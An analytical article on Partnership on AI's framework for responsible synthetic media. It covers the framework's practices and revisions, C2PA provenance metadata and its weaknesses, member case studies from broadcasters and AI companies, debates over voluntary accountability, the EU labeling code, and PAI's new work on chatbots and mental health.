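| Platforms | Identify harmful synthetic media through "reasonable" technical methods, user reports and staff (18); promptly label, downrank or remove it, or intervene in another way (19); teach users about synthetic media and the platform's rules (20) |

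Publishers have more to do than platforms before releasing content, which is fair because they choose what to release. Platforms mostly respond to what users have already posted, and the framework's practices for them do not include checking consent.

Practice 17 is poorly suited to news. It has no exception for satire, so a broadcaster might need a politician's consent to show a parody that its creator could make without consent. Read literally, it might even require a news program to get consent from the anonymous maker of a deepfake the program wants to expose. PAI presumably did not intend this, since Practice 15 allows reporting on harmful synthetic media with proper labels.

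### From commitments to recommendations

The draft had contained commitments in the form "we will". PAI turned them into recommendations and weakened several:

| Subject | Draft, summer 2022 | Final text, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Help for detectors | Share relevant data from generation tools with detection efforts | Support research on what data to share |
| Platforms' detection results | Publish detection rates, false positives and false negatives | No equivalent |
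| Organizations' own policies | Adhere to them, enforce them and report on them | Publish them and seek to enforce them |
| Creators and consent | Ensure informed consent from the people depicted | Be open about how they obtained consent, with an exception for art, satire and expression |

Other changes made the framework stricter. The draft asked platforms to act on media that was "intentionally misleading and harmful", while the final text requires only that it be harmful. This is an improvement, because platforms often cannot know what an uploader intended. PAI also added the demanding standard for publishers' labels in practice 15. PAI's account of the drafting lists the meetings but not who asked for which change.

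The loss of public detection results matters most because so much of the remaining wording depends on an organization's own judgment. PAI sets no minimum detection rate and no deadline for a "prompt" response. A platform with a poor detector will confidently detect very little, so it will have little to disclose under practice 12. Without published error rates, outsiders cannot easily tell whether such a platform is being careful or making little effort.

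### Direct and indirect disclosure

Direct disclosure is a notice that the audience sees or hears, such as a label or a spoken disclaimer. Indirect disclosure is a machine-readable signal in or attached to a file. Organizations can use indirect disclosure to produce direct disclosure. For example, Fortune (2024) reported that in May 2024 TikTok began reading signed metadata in images and videos to label AI-generated content automatically.

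PAI says that disclosure can be "direct and/or indirect", depending on the use and context. This flexibility is useful for films, where a permanent label on every synthetic background would be excessive. But a creator could also rely on a hidden signal alone, and viewers would not be told that the content was synthetic unless another company read the signal and displayed a label. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drafted a report on synthetic content, Partnership on AI (2024) urged it to use the two terms consistently and explain how indirect signals inform what people see.

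### How C2PA's signed metadata works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for signed provenance data, known as Content Credentials. As C2PA explains it, the process has five main steps:

1. A camera, editing program or AI generator records statements about a file, such as when it originated, which edits followed and whether AI was involved.
2. The software computes a cryptographic hash of the content. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters even a tiny part of the content.
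3. The software puts the statements and the hash into a manifest, then signs it with a private key. A certificate connects the key to the signer.
4. The manifest usually travels inside the file.
5. A checking program computes the hash again and compares the two. It also verifies the signature with the matching public key and checks the signer against a list of trusted ones.

If someone alters a protected part of the picture, the hashes no longer match, and if they alter the statements, the signature is no longer valid.

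A valid signature does not prove that a picture is true, because a photograph of a staged event can also have valid credentials. Young and colleagues stress that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. The edit history may also be incomplete, because a program that does not support the standard can crop an image without recording the change.

A screenshot is often enough to remove the metadata. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that deterring removal would mean treating missing metadata as grounds for suspicion, so genuine media would need credentials too. C2PA advises against assuming that media without credentials is less trustworthy. C2PA's partial remedy for removal is to keep a copy of the manifest online and use an invisible watermark or a fingerprint to find it. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a watermark holds less information than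 a manifest but can survive long enough to lead back to it.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz et al., 2026) examined versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the C2PA standard and concluded that they failed to meet their own security goals. In one case, a photographer used a Nikon camera to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one of Adobe's checking tools still reported the signature as valid, while another company's tool reported it as invalid. The researchers also changed the GPS location in a signed photo from a Google phone, and a checking tool displayed the false location without a warning. They considered C2PA promising but advised against relying on it yet for journalism or legal evidence.

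C2PA is separate from PAI, but they share many participants. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, Truepic was a founding member, and Adobe, Google and Meta take part. WITNESS led C2PA's assessment of possible harms and misuse. The Framework gives C2PA as an example in practices 5, 11, 12 and 16, and names no other disclosure standard. The summer draft referred only to cryptographic provenance in general, so PAI added the name later. C2PA was an obvious example, though some of the organizations that led the drafting had already invested in it.

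### The glossary

The Framework's vocabulary was sometimes confusing. It listed watermarking under direct disclosure, for instance, but practice 8 also treated watermarks as signals for others to discover. After seven workshops with the 18 supporters, PAI sorted out the terms in *Building a Glossary for Synthetic Media Transparency Methods*, which Young and colleagues date to 2023. A visible watermark is something people can see or hear, while an invisible one needs a special detector. The glossary's other main distinctions are between these methods:

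| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Invisible watermark | Someone changes the content itself in ways that people cannot perceive |
| Cryptographic fingerprint | A database stores a hash that matches only an identical copy |
| Perceptual fingerprint | A database stores a hash that still matches after minor changes |
| Signed metadata | Information attached to the file has a cryptographic signature, as in C2PA |
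| Unsigned metadata | Information attached to the file has no such protection, so people may be able to change it unnoticed |
| Synthetic media detection | Software looks for traces that the generator left unintentionally |

Detection is the only method in the table that works without someone deliberately adding or storing a signal. PAI calls the others "proactive" and warns that bad actors will not use them and may tamper with existing signals. It also notes that many people use "provenance" to mean metadata alone, while some of its partners use it for every kind of indirect disclosure.

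In *Advancing Transparency of AI-Generated Media in the EU Code of Practice*, PAI later recommended combining watermarks, fingerprints and signed metadata. Young and colleagues preferred signed metadata linked to an invisible watermark. They found fingerprints useful to human investigators, but costly at scale and unsuitable for high-confidence results.

### An example with a cloned voice

Suppose an insurance company wants a radio advertisement in the voice of a retired tennis champion, who agrees to let an advertising agency clone it.

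The startup that sells the cloning software is a Builder. It should explain the software's limits and risks (4), offer ways to disclose that the voice is synthetic (5) and do its best to put an inaudible watermark in the recording (6). It should also publish rules, which might ban cloning voices without permission, and try to enforce them (9).

The agency and the insurance company are Creators. They should be open about how the champion consented (10) and disclose the cloning (11), because listeners may otherwise think the champion recorded the endorsement in person. A sentence at the end of the advertisement would make the cloning clear. The agency could argue that the startup's watermark is sufficient indirect disclosure, even though no listener would hear it.

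The radio station is a publisher, so it can't make that argument as easily. It should have a policy (13), make it clear to any reasonable listener that the voice is synthetic (15), and ensure that the champion agreed to the broadcast as well as the cloning (17). If it later discovers that the agency lied about consent and the advertisement is harmful, it should act promptly (14).

The insurance company then posts the advertisement on a social network. If the network can read the watermark, it can confidently add a label (12). Its rules should already tell users whether cloned voices are allowed (20).

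If a fraudster copies the champion's voice with a program other than the startup's and uses it to sell fake insurance, the startup's precautions do not help. The champion has not consented, and the recording probably has no watermark. The network has to find it with detectors, user reports or staff (18) and then label it, reduce its reach or remove it (19).

### Joining the Framework

PAI compares the Framework to "a constitution, not a set of laws". Organizations that formally join, called supporters, agree to take part in a community of practice and contribute a case example or analysis every year. PAI also expected them to attend one or two meetings in 2023. PAI does not audit or certify supporters.

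Under the formal terms, supporters commit to discuss and report on the practices but do not have to follow all 20 to join. These terms are weaker than MIT Technology Review's account, which described part of the arrangement as a pact by the companies to tell users about AI-generated content and research ways to do so. PAI planned to review the text every year, and the Steering Committee could call for a review at any time.

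The 18 supporters joined in four groups, all in 2023:

| Date | Supporters |
|---|---|
| February 27 | Adobe, BBC, Bumble (a dating app), CBC/Radio-Canada, D-ID and Synthesia (AI video companies), OpenAI, Respeecher (a voice-cloning company), TikTok, WITNESS |
| June 14 | Meta, Microsoft |
| July 14 | Google |
| By September 26 | Code for Africa (a digital democracy nonprofit), Meedan, the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, Thorn (a child safety nonprofit), Truepic (a provenance technology company) |

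The first three dates come from PAI's press releases, including *Industry Leaders and Advocates Launch Framework for Responsible Use of AI-Generated Media*, *PAI Announces Meta and Microsoft to Join Framework for Collective Action* (2023) and *PAI Announces Google to Join Framework for Collective Action on Synthetic Media*. PAI's announcement of the last five, *PAI Welcomes Diverse Cohort of Partners to Synthetic Media Framework*, is undated, but Truepic (2023) named all five when it announced its own membership on September 26.

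Microsoft helped lead the drafting but did not join until almost four months after the launch. Stability AI, the company behind the open-source image generator Stable Diffusion, was never among the 18 organizations that joined. Anyone could run Stable Diffusion without accepting a participating company's restrictions.

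## Case studies, assessment and the successor program, 2024 to 2026

Supporters of the Framework did not have to follow all 20 practices, but they did have to write about how they applied them. PAI published their case studies in three rounds:

| Date | Contributors | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| March 12, 2024 | Adobe, BBC, Bumble, CBC/Radio-Canada, D-ID, OpenAI, Respeecher, Synthesia, TikTok, WITNESS, and PAI itself | Transparency, consent, responsible and harmful uses |
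| November 19, 2024 | Meta, Microsoft, Thorn, Truepic, researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI | Direct disclosure |
| March 19, 2025 | Code for Africa, Google, Meedan | Elections, misleading content about women in South Asia, labels |

Each of the 18 supporters contributed one case. The template was open-ended, so a company could describe one hard decision or its policies in general. In *From Principles to Practices*, PAI's analysis of the first round, Leibowicz and Cardona (2024) wrote that PAI had pushed contributors hard for more detail.

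### Two broadcasters and a hidden face

The BBC and CBC considered similar technology for similar reasons, but only the BBC used it. The BBC had commissioned a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous, whose members traditionally do not reveal their identity outside meetings. Blurring so many faces would have weakened the film, and some viewers associate blurred faces with criminals. A graphics company gave the interviewees synthetic faces, with their consent. The narrator explained this at the start, and whenever an interviewee appeared, a caption said that faces had been digitally altered. According to the BBC's account, published by Partnership on AI, the face swaps cost extra and the crew had to film all the key interviews on one day, but the disclosures added no cost.

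CBC News was preparing a report on online romance fraud. One victim, a teacher in his early fifties, had lost tens of thousands of dollars and had not told his family. Producers found software that would replace him with a virtual man of about the same age, with a different voice but the same tone and emotions. CBC's standards office refused. In Partnership on AI's *How CBC News decided against using AI* (2024), the broadcaster gave three main reasons:

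- It did not know how the software company would handle the private footage.
- The invented face might resemble a real person, or its features might offer clues to the source's identity.
- Even with a label, viewers would form an impression of a personality that might not match the real man's.

CBC's editor in chief later ruled out AI-generated voices and likenesses for confidential sources altogether.

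Both broadcasters' decisions depended on guesses about how viewers would understand the technique. The BBC had not studied whether its audience understood the disclosures, and CBC said it had no data on the risk of misleading people. The BBC could explain the technique at the start of its program, which may be harder in a short news report.

The Framework allows either decision, since it covers consent and disclosure but not when a newsroom should use a synthetic face. It also had little effect on the outcome. The documentary aired on December 7, 2022, almost three months before PAI published the Framework, although the BBC was already advising PAI on the draft. CBC relied entirely on its own journalistic standards, which it described as more restrictive.

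The BBC also raised the concern that if hiding a face becomes easy and looks good on screen, journalists could grant anonymity to people they should press to speak in public. The Framework does not address this.

### OpenAI's detectors

In January 2023, OpenAI released a detector for AI-written text. It withdrew the tool that July because accuracy was low and people might use it for important decisions despite the warnings. The company described this failure in Partnership on AI's *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL·E image* (2024), which is mainly about its later approach to images.

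OpenAI chose to build a detector for images from its own generator, DALL·E 3, because it judged metadata and invisible watermarks too easy to remove or evade. In early internal tests, the detector was more than 99% accurate on unmodified images and more than 95% accurate after common changes such as cropping and compression. OpenAI gave no separate false alarm rate, and the figures do not apply to images from other companies' generators.

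OpenAI would decide who could use the detector, so the public would not learn anything directly from it. The company wanted to start with trusted testers, such as journalists, platforms and researchers, but found no guidance in the Framework on who should have access. PAI had studied this problem in its work on the detection dilemma but had left the results out of the Framework. OpenAI also complained that the Framework recommended disclosure without discussing its drawbacks or which goals should come first when they conflict.

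OpenAI later adopted both methods it had passed over. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance*, it began adding Content Credentials to DALL·E 3 images in 2024, and has since added Google's SynthID watermark and previewed a public tool for checking whether an image came from OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* points out that these steps do not address images from less scrupulous sources.

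### Labels that say "AI"

Meta began labeling posts "Made with AI" in May 2024. It soon found that the label also appeared on content with only minor AI edits, which surprised many of the people who posted it. According to Partnership on AI, Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which covers both editing and generation. The new label is less likely to be wrong, but it gives viewers less information unless they look for the details.

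In Partnership on AI's *How Google's research informed its approach to direct disclosure*, Google argued that labels showing only whether AI was used can make it harder to judge whether content is trustworthy. Like First Draft, Google worried that people would take unlabeled media for authentic. Widespread synthetic media also makes it easier for dishonest people to dismiss genuine recordings as fake, a problem known as the liar's dividend. Google favored prominent labels where deception could do serious harm. It also wanted people to be able to find out where an image came from, how old it is and where else it has appeared.

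YouTube, Google's own video platform, still relies partly on creators to disclose AI use. Its *Disclosing use of GenAI content* tells creators to answer "Yes" under "AI use" if they have used AI to generate or meaningfully alter realistic content. YouTube then adds a label, which may appear on the video player if the content is photorealistic.

Code for Africa's case concerned a video advertisement showing South Africa's flag burning, which the main opposition party released in May 2024, weeks before the general election. The video outraged many people, and the president called it treasonous. Code for Africa recommended full disclosure of all AI-generated or AI-edited content. Partnership on AI's *From Deepfakes to Disclosure* described the video as AI-generated and argued that a label could have reduced the backlash and kept attention on the party's message.

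But the video may not have involved AI. Daily Maverick (2024) quoted an unnamed senior executive at a large South African advertising company, who attributed it to "stock-standard animation tools" and said AI would have done a better job. If this one person's opinion is correct, an "AI-generated" label would have been false, although the Framework's broad definition of synthetic media would still cover the video. A label might not have calmed the critics either, since people can object to a party showing the flag in flames without believing that anyone burned a real one. The election is also weak evidence of a wider threat, since *Generative AI and its Influence on South Africa's 2024 Elections* (2024) found only limited AI-driven disinformation.

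Labels are least useful against child sexual abuse material. The Stanford researchers explained that the harm occurs as soon as someone creates the material, and that offenders have little reason to label it. They still wanted toolmakers to build in disclosure, because it can help investigators and platforms' safety teams. Thorn concentrated on prevention, urging developers to keep abuse material out of training data and hosting sites to remove models that can produce it.

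### PAI's conclusions

From the first 11 cases, Leibowicz and Cardona drew seven recommendations:

1. Companies that make synthetic media tools should moderate what people create with them. Synthesia, for example, had stopped customers from making misleading videos about cryptocurrency and sexual health.
2. Organizations should document how they decide borderline cases. The authors doubted that voluntary commitments alone would achieve this.
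3. Toolmakers should add machine-readable signals to their output. TikTok and Bumble both said that this would help them identify synthetic media.
4. Labels need to come with broader public education.
5. Creative works should carry labels too, but in a form that suits the work. Respeecher had warned that labeling a character's voice could spoil a story. The documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* used halos above people whose faces the filmmakers had altered.
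6. Creators should seek consent when they use a real person's likeness. If the person is dead or missing, they can ask relatives. D-ID did this for videos of murdered victims of domestic violence, and the families helped write the scripts.
7. Satirists should consider how powerful and how public their target is, and what harm might follow, when deciding about consent.

The last two partly clarify the Framework's vague exception for "reasonable" artistic and satirical uses, but they do not settle hard cases. For instance, a satirist could make a deepfake of Joe Biden stumbling through a speech about voting, and someone else could use satire as an excuse for misleading voters.

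After the second round, Partnership on AI (2024) called for descriptive context about all content, whether or not it involved AI, and for a better definition of which uses of AI are material. *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2025) developed this into a system in which platforms would show the same symbol on every kind of media, including genuine photographs. Users could click it to see details such as the creator, the source and the AI model, with privacy protected. Platforms would reserve prominent labels for high-risk content, and the industry would agree on which edits matter enough to disclose.

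The change makes sense because ordinary cameras and editing programs increasingly use AI, so its use is weak evidence that a picture is misleading. Asking for context on genuine media also reduces the risk that people will trust whatever has no AI label. But participants in Leibowicz's interview study pointed to audience research suggesting that people have little interest in detailed edit histories and want to know whether something is true or false. Companies are reluctant to make that judgment, so PAI's system could give viewers a lot of information without answering their main question. The 2025 recommendations call for regular user testing, which could show how serious this problem is.

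### Voluntary rules and accountability

Critics of voluntary AI rules say that nobody enforces them and that companies use them to fend off regulation. Leibowicz and Cardona conceded that the second criticism is "often true", but replied that the law had not kept up with synthetic media and that organizations wanted guidance in the meantime. PAI could not force supporters to follow the practices, though it could insist on case studies, which outsiders could use to hold supporters to account.

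PAI got a case study from every supporter, including the largest companies, although Google's appeared 20 months after it joined. That is an achievement for a nonprofit with no legal powers, but the accountability is weak. Supporters chose what to write about, and PAI did not audit them, so a company could describe a success and leave out its failures. Platforms also did not have to publish detection and error rates, which PAI had removed from the draft Framework.

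The cases also contain little evidence that the Framework changed decisions. D-ID made the clearest claim in a Partnership on AI press release, *PAI Celebrates 1-Year Anniversary of Synthetic Media Framework*. It said the Framework had guided its work with the victims' families, but did not say what it would have done otherwise.

Leibowicz's 2025 study gives a more critical picture. Leibowicz interviewed 23 people. Thirteen came from organizations that had taken part in the Deepfake Detection Challenge or the Framework (seven from industry, three from the media and three from civil society), and ten were policymakers (six from North America and four from Europe). Several people in both groups valued voluntary guidance as a way to reach early agreement and inform later laws, but many said it could not replace regulation. One policymaker called voluntary commitments "bogus". An industry participant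 who had worked on such commitments said they were "not effective at motivating action of any kind", though useful for understanding why companies sign up.

In the paper, Leibowicz discloses being a full-time PAI employee, having led both projects, and knowing several of the interviewees professionally. Leibowicz did the research as a doctoral student at Oxford and says PAI had no editorial control. Leibowicz acknowledges that the 13 interviewees from PAI's projects were probably inclined to favor this kind of collaboration, having taken part in it. The industry participant's criticism is therefore more informative than praise from the same group. The ten policymakers had not taken part, and Leibowicz included them partly to hear from people who might be more critical of PAI. PAI's staff also wrote the 2024 and 2025 analyses, both of which relied on what supporters reported about themselves.

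### Annual reports and revisions

Supporters had agreed to contribute a case or analysis every year, but the Framework's website, Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, lists only one from each. The ten organizations that joined at the launch published theirs in March 2024, so a second would have been due in 2025. Instead, PAI announced in March 2025 that it was nearing the end of case collection "in its current format". The work had taken PAI and the supporters a great deal of time. Leibowicz and Cardona had already suggested collecting shorter entries, as the AI Incident Database does.

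PAI had also promised to revise the Framework every year. In 2024, Leibowicz and Cardona listed six likely changes:

- recommending more than one disclosure method, to make up for the weaknesses of each
- calling for disclosure methods that work across different companies' systems
- explaining how to label different kinds of creative work
- covering consent for people who are dead or missing
- giving more help with consent from real people whose images appear in synthetic media
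- setting a clearer threshold for when media is "synthetic enough" to need direct disclosure

In March 2025, PAI again said that it would update the Framework in the coming months. It has since added the final case studies to the website, but the Framework's text still has the original 20 practices and none of these six changes. Some of the ideas appear in the June 2025 recommendations, including advice on consent from relatives and a call for industry-wide thresholds. PAI describes those recommendations as its own, and supporters never formally signed on to them.

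### Elections and public policy

PAI's own case study examined election deepfakes, including a robocall that imitated Biden's voice and misled people about voting. PAI also discussed OpenAI's decision to block DALL·E images of public figures such as Barack Obama. The block prevents some deception but also prevents satire, and PAI wanted OpenAI to explain how it had weighed the two.

PAI then held eight meetings on generative AI in elections, where organizations presented their work and received criticism from peers. CIPESA, which works on technology policy in Africa, joined for the last three, along with the Center for Democracy & Technology and Digital Action. The 2025 recommendations included strict disclosure rules for synthetic media about elections and dedicated teams to respond to election deepfakes. Another was that policymakers provide for debunking during the silent periods before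 a vote, when many countries restrict campaigning.

PAI commented on NIST's draft report on synthetic content and later planned to share lessons from the first cases with NIST's US AI Safety Institute. PAI now says that policymakers "from NIST to the EU AI Act" have cited the Framework. Citations show that officials knew of PAI's work, but not that it changed their decisions.

The European Union has gone beyond voluntary guidance by making transparency duties law, including the labeling of deepfakes. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), these duties under the AI Act apply from August 2, 2026, and the final code came out on June 10. The code is voluntary and gives practical steps for companies that provide or use generative AI.

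PAI submitted recommendations for the code. HumanXAI's *The Transparency Ecosystem Takes Shape* (2026) reports that PAI called for several layers of marking, different levels of access to detectors, and standard disclosure icons. The access proposal follows from PAI's research on the detection dilemma, and the icon proposal follows from its 2025 recommendations. OpenAI has announced its support for the final code. The law now requires companies that operate in the EU to do some of what PAI recommended.

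### AI and Human Connection

In 2025, PAI made its media work part of a broader program on how AI affects people's relationships, knowledge and well-being. Partnership on AI's *AI & Human Connection* lists two active areas of work: synthetic and manipulated content, and AI and psychological well-being. PAI launched the second in fall 2026.

The new work began with a two-day workshop on AI and suicide prevention in March 2026. AI companies, clinicians, researchers, civil society groups and people with personal experience of the subject took part. PAI is now writing guidance on how general-purpose chatbots should respond to people in a mental health crisis, including those thinking about suicide or self-harm. The guidance will cover model and product design and company policies. PAI plans to release a first version in late 2026, then take public comments and publish the final version in 2027.

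PAI is modeling this guidance on the synthetic media framework, which it says 18 institutions have "adopted", although they agreed only to report on it. The same terms would suit crisis guidance poorly, because one case study chosen by the company would not show how often its chatbot responds dangerously to a suicidal user. PAI's description of the project includes a timetable but no reporting requirement.
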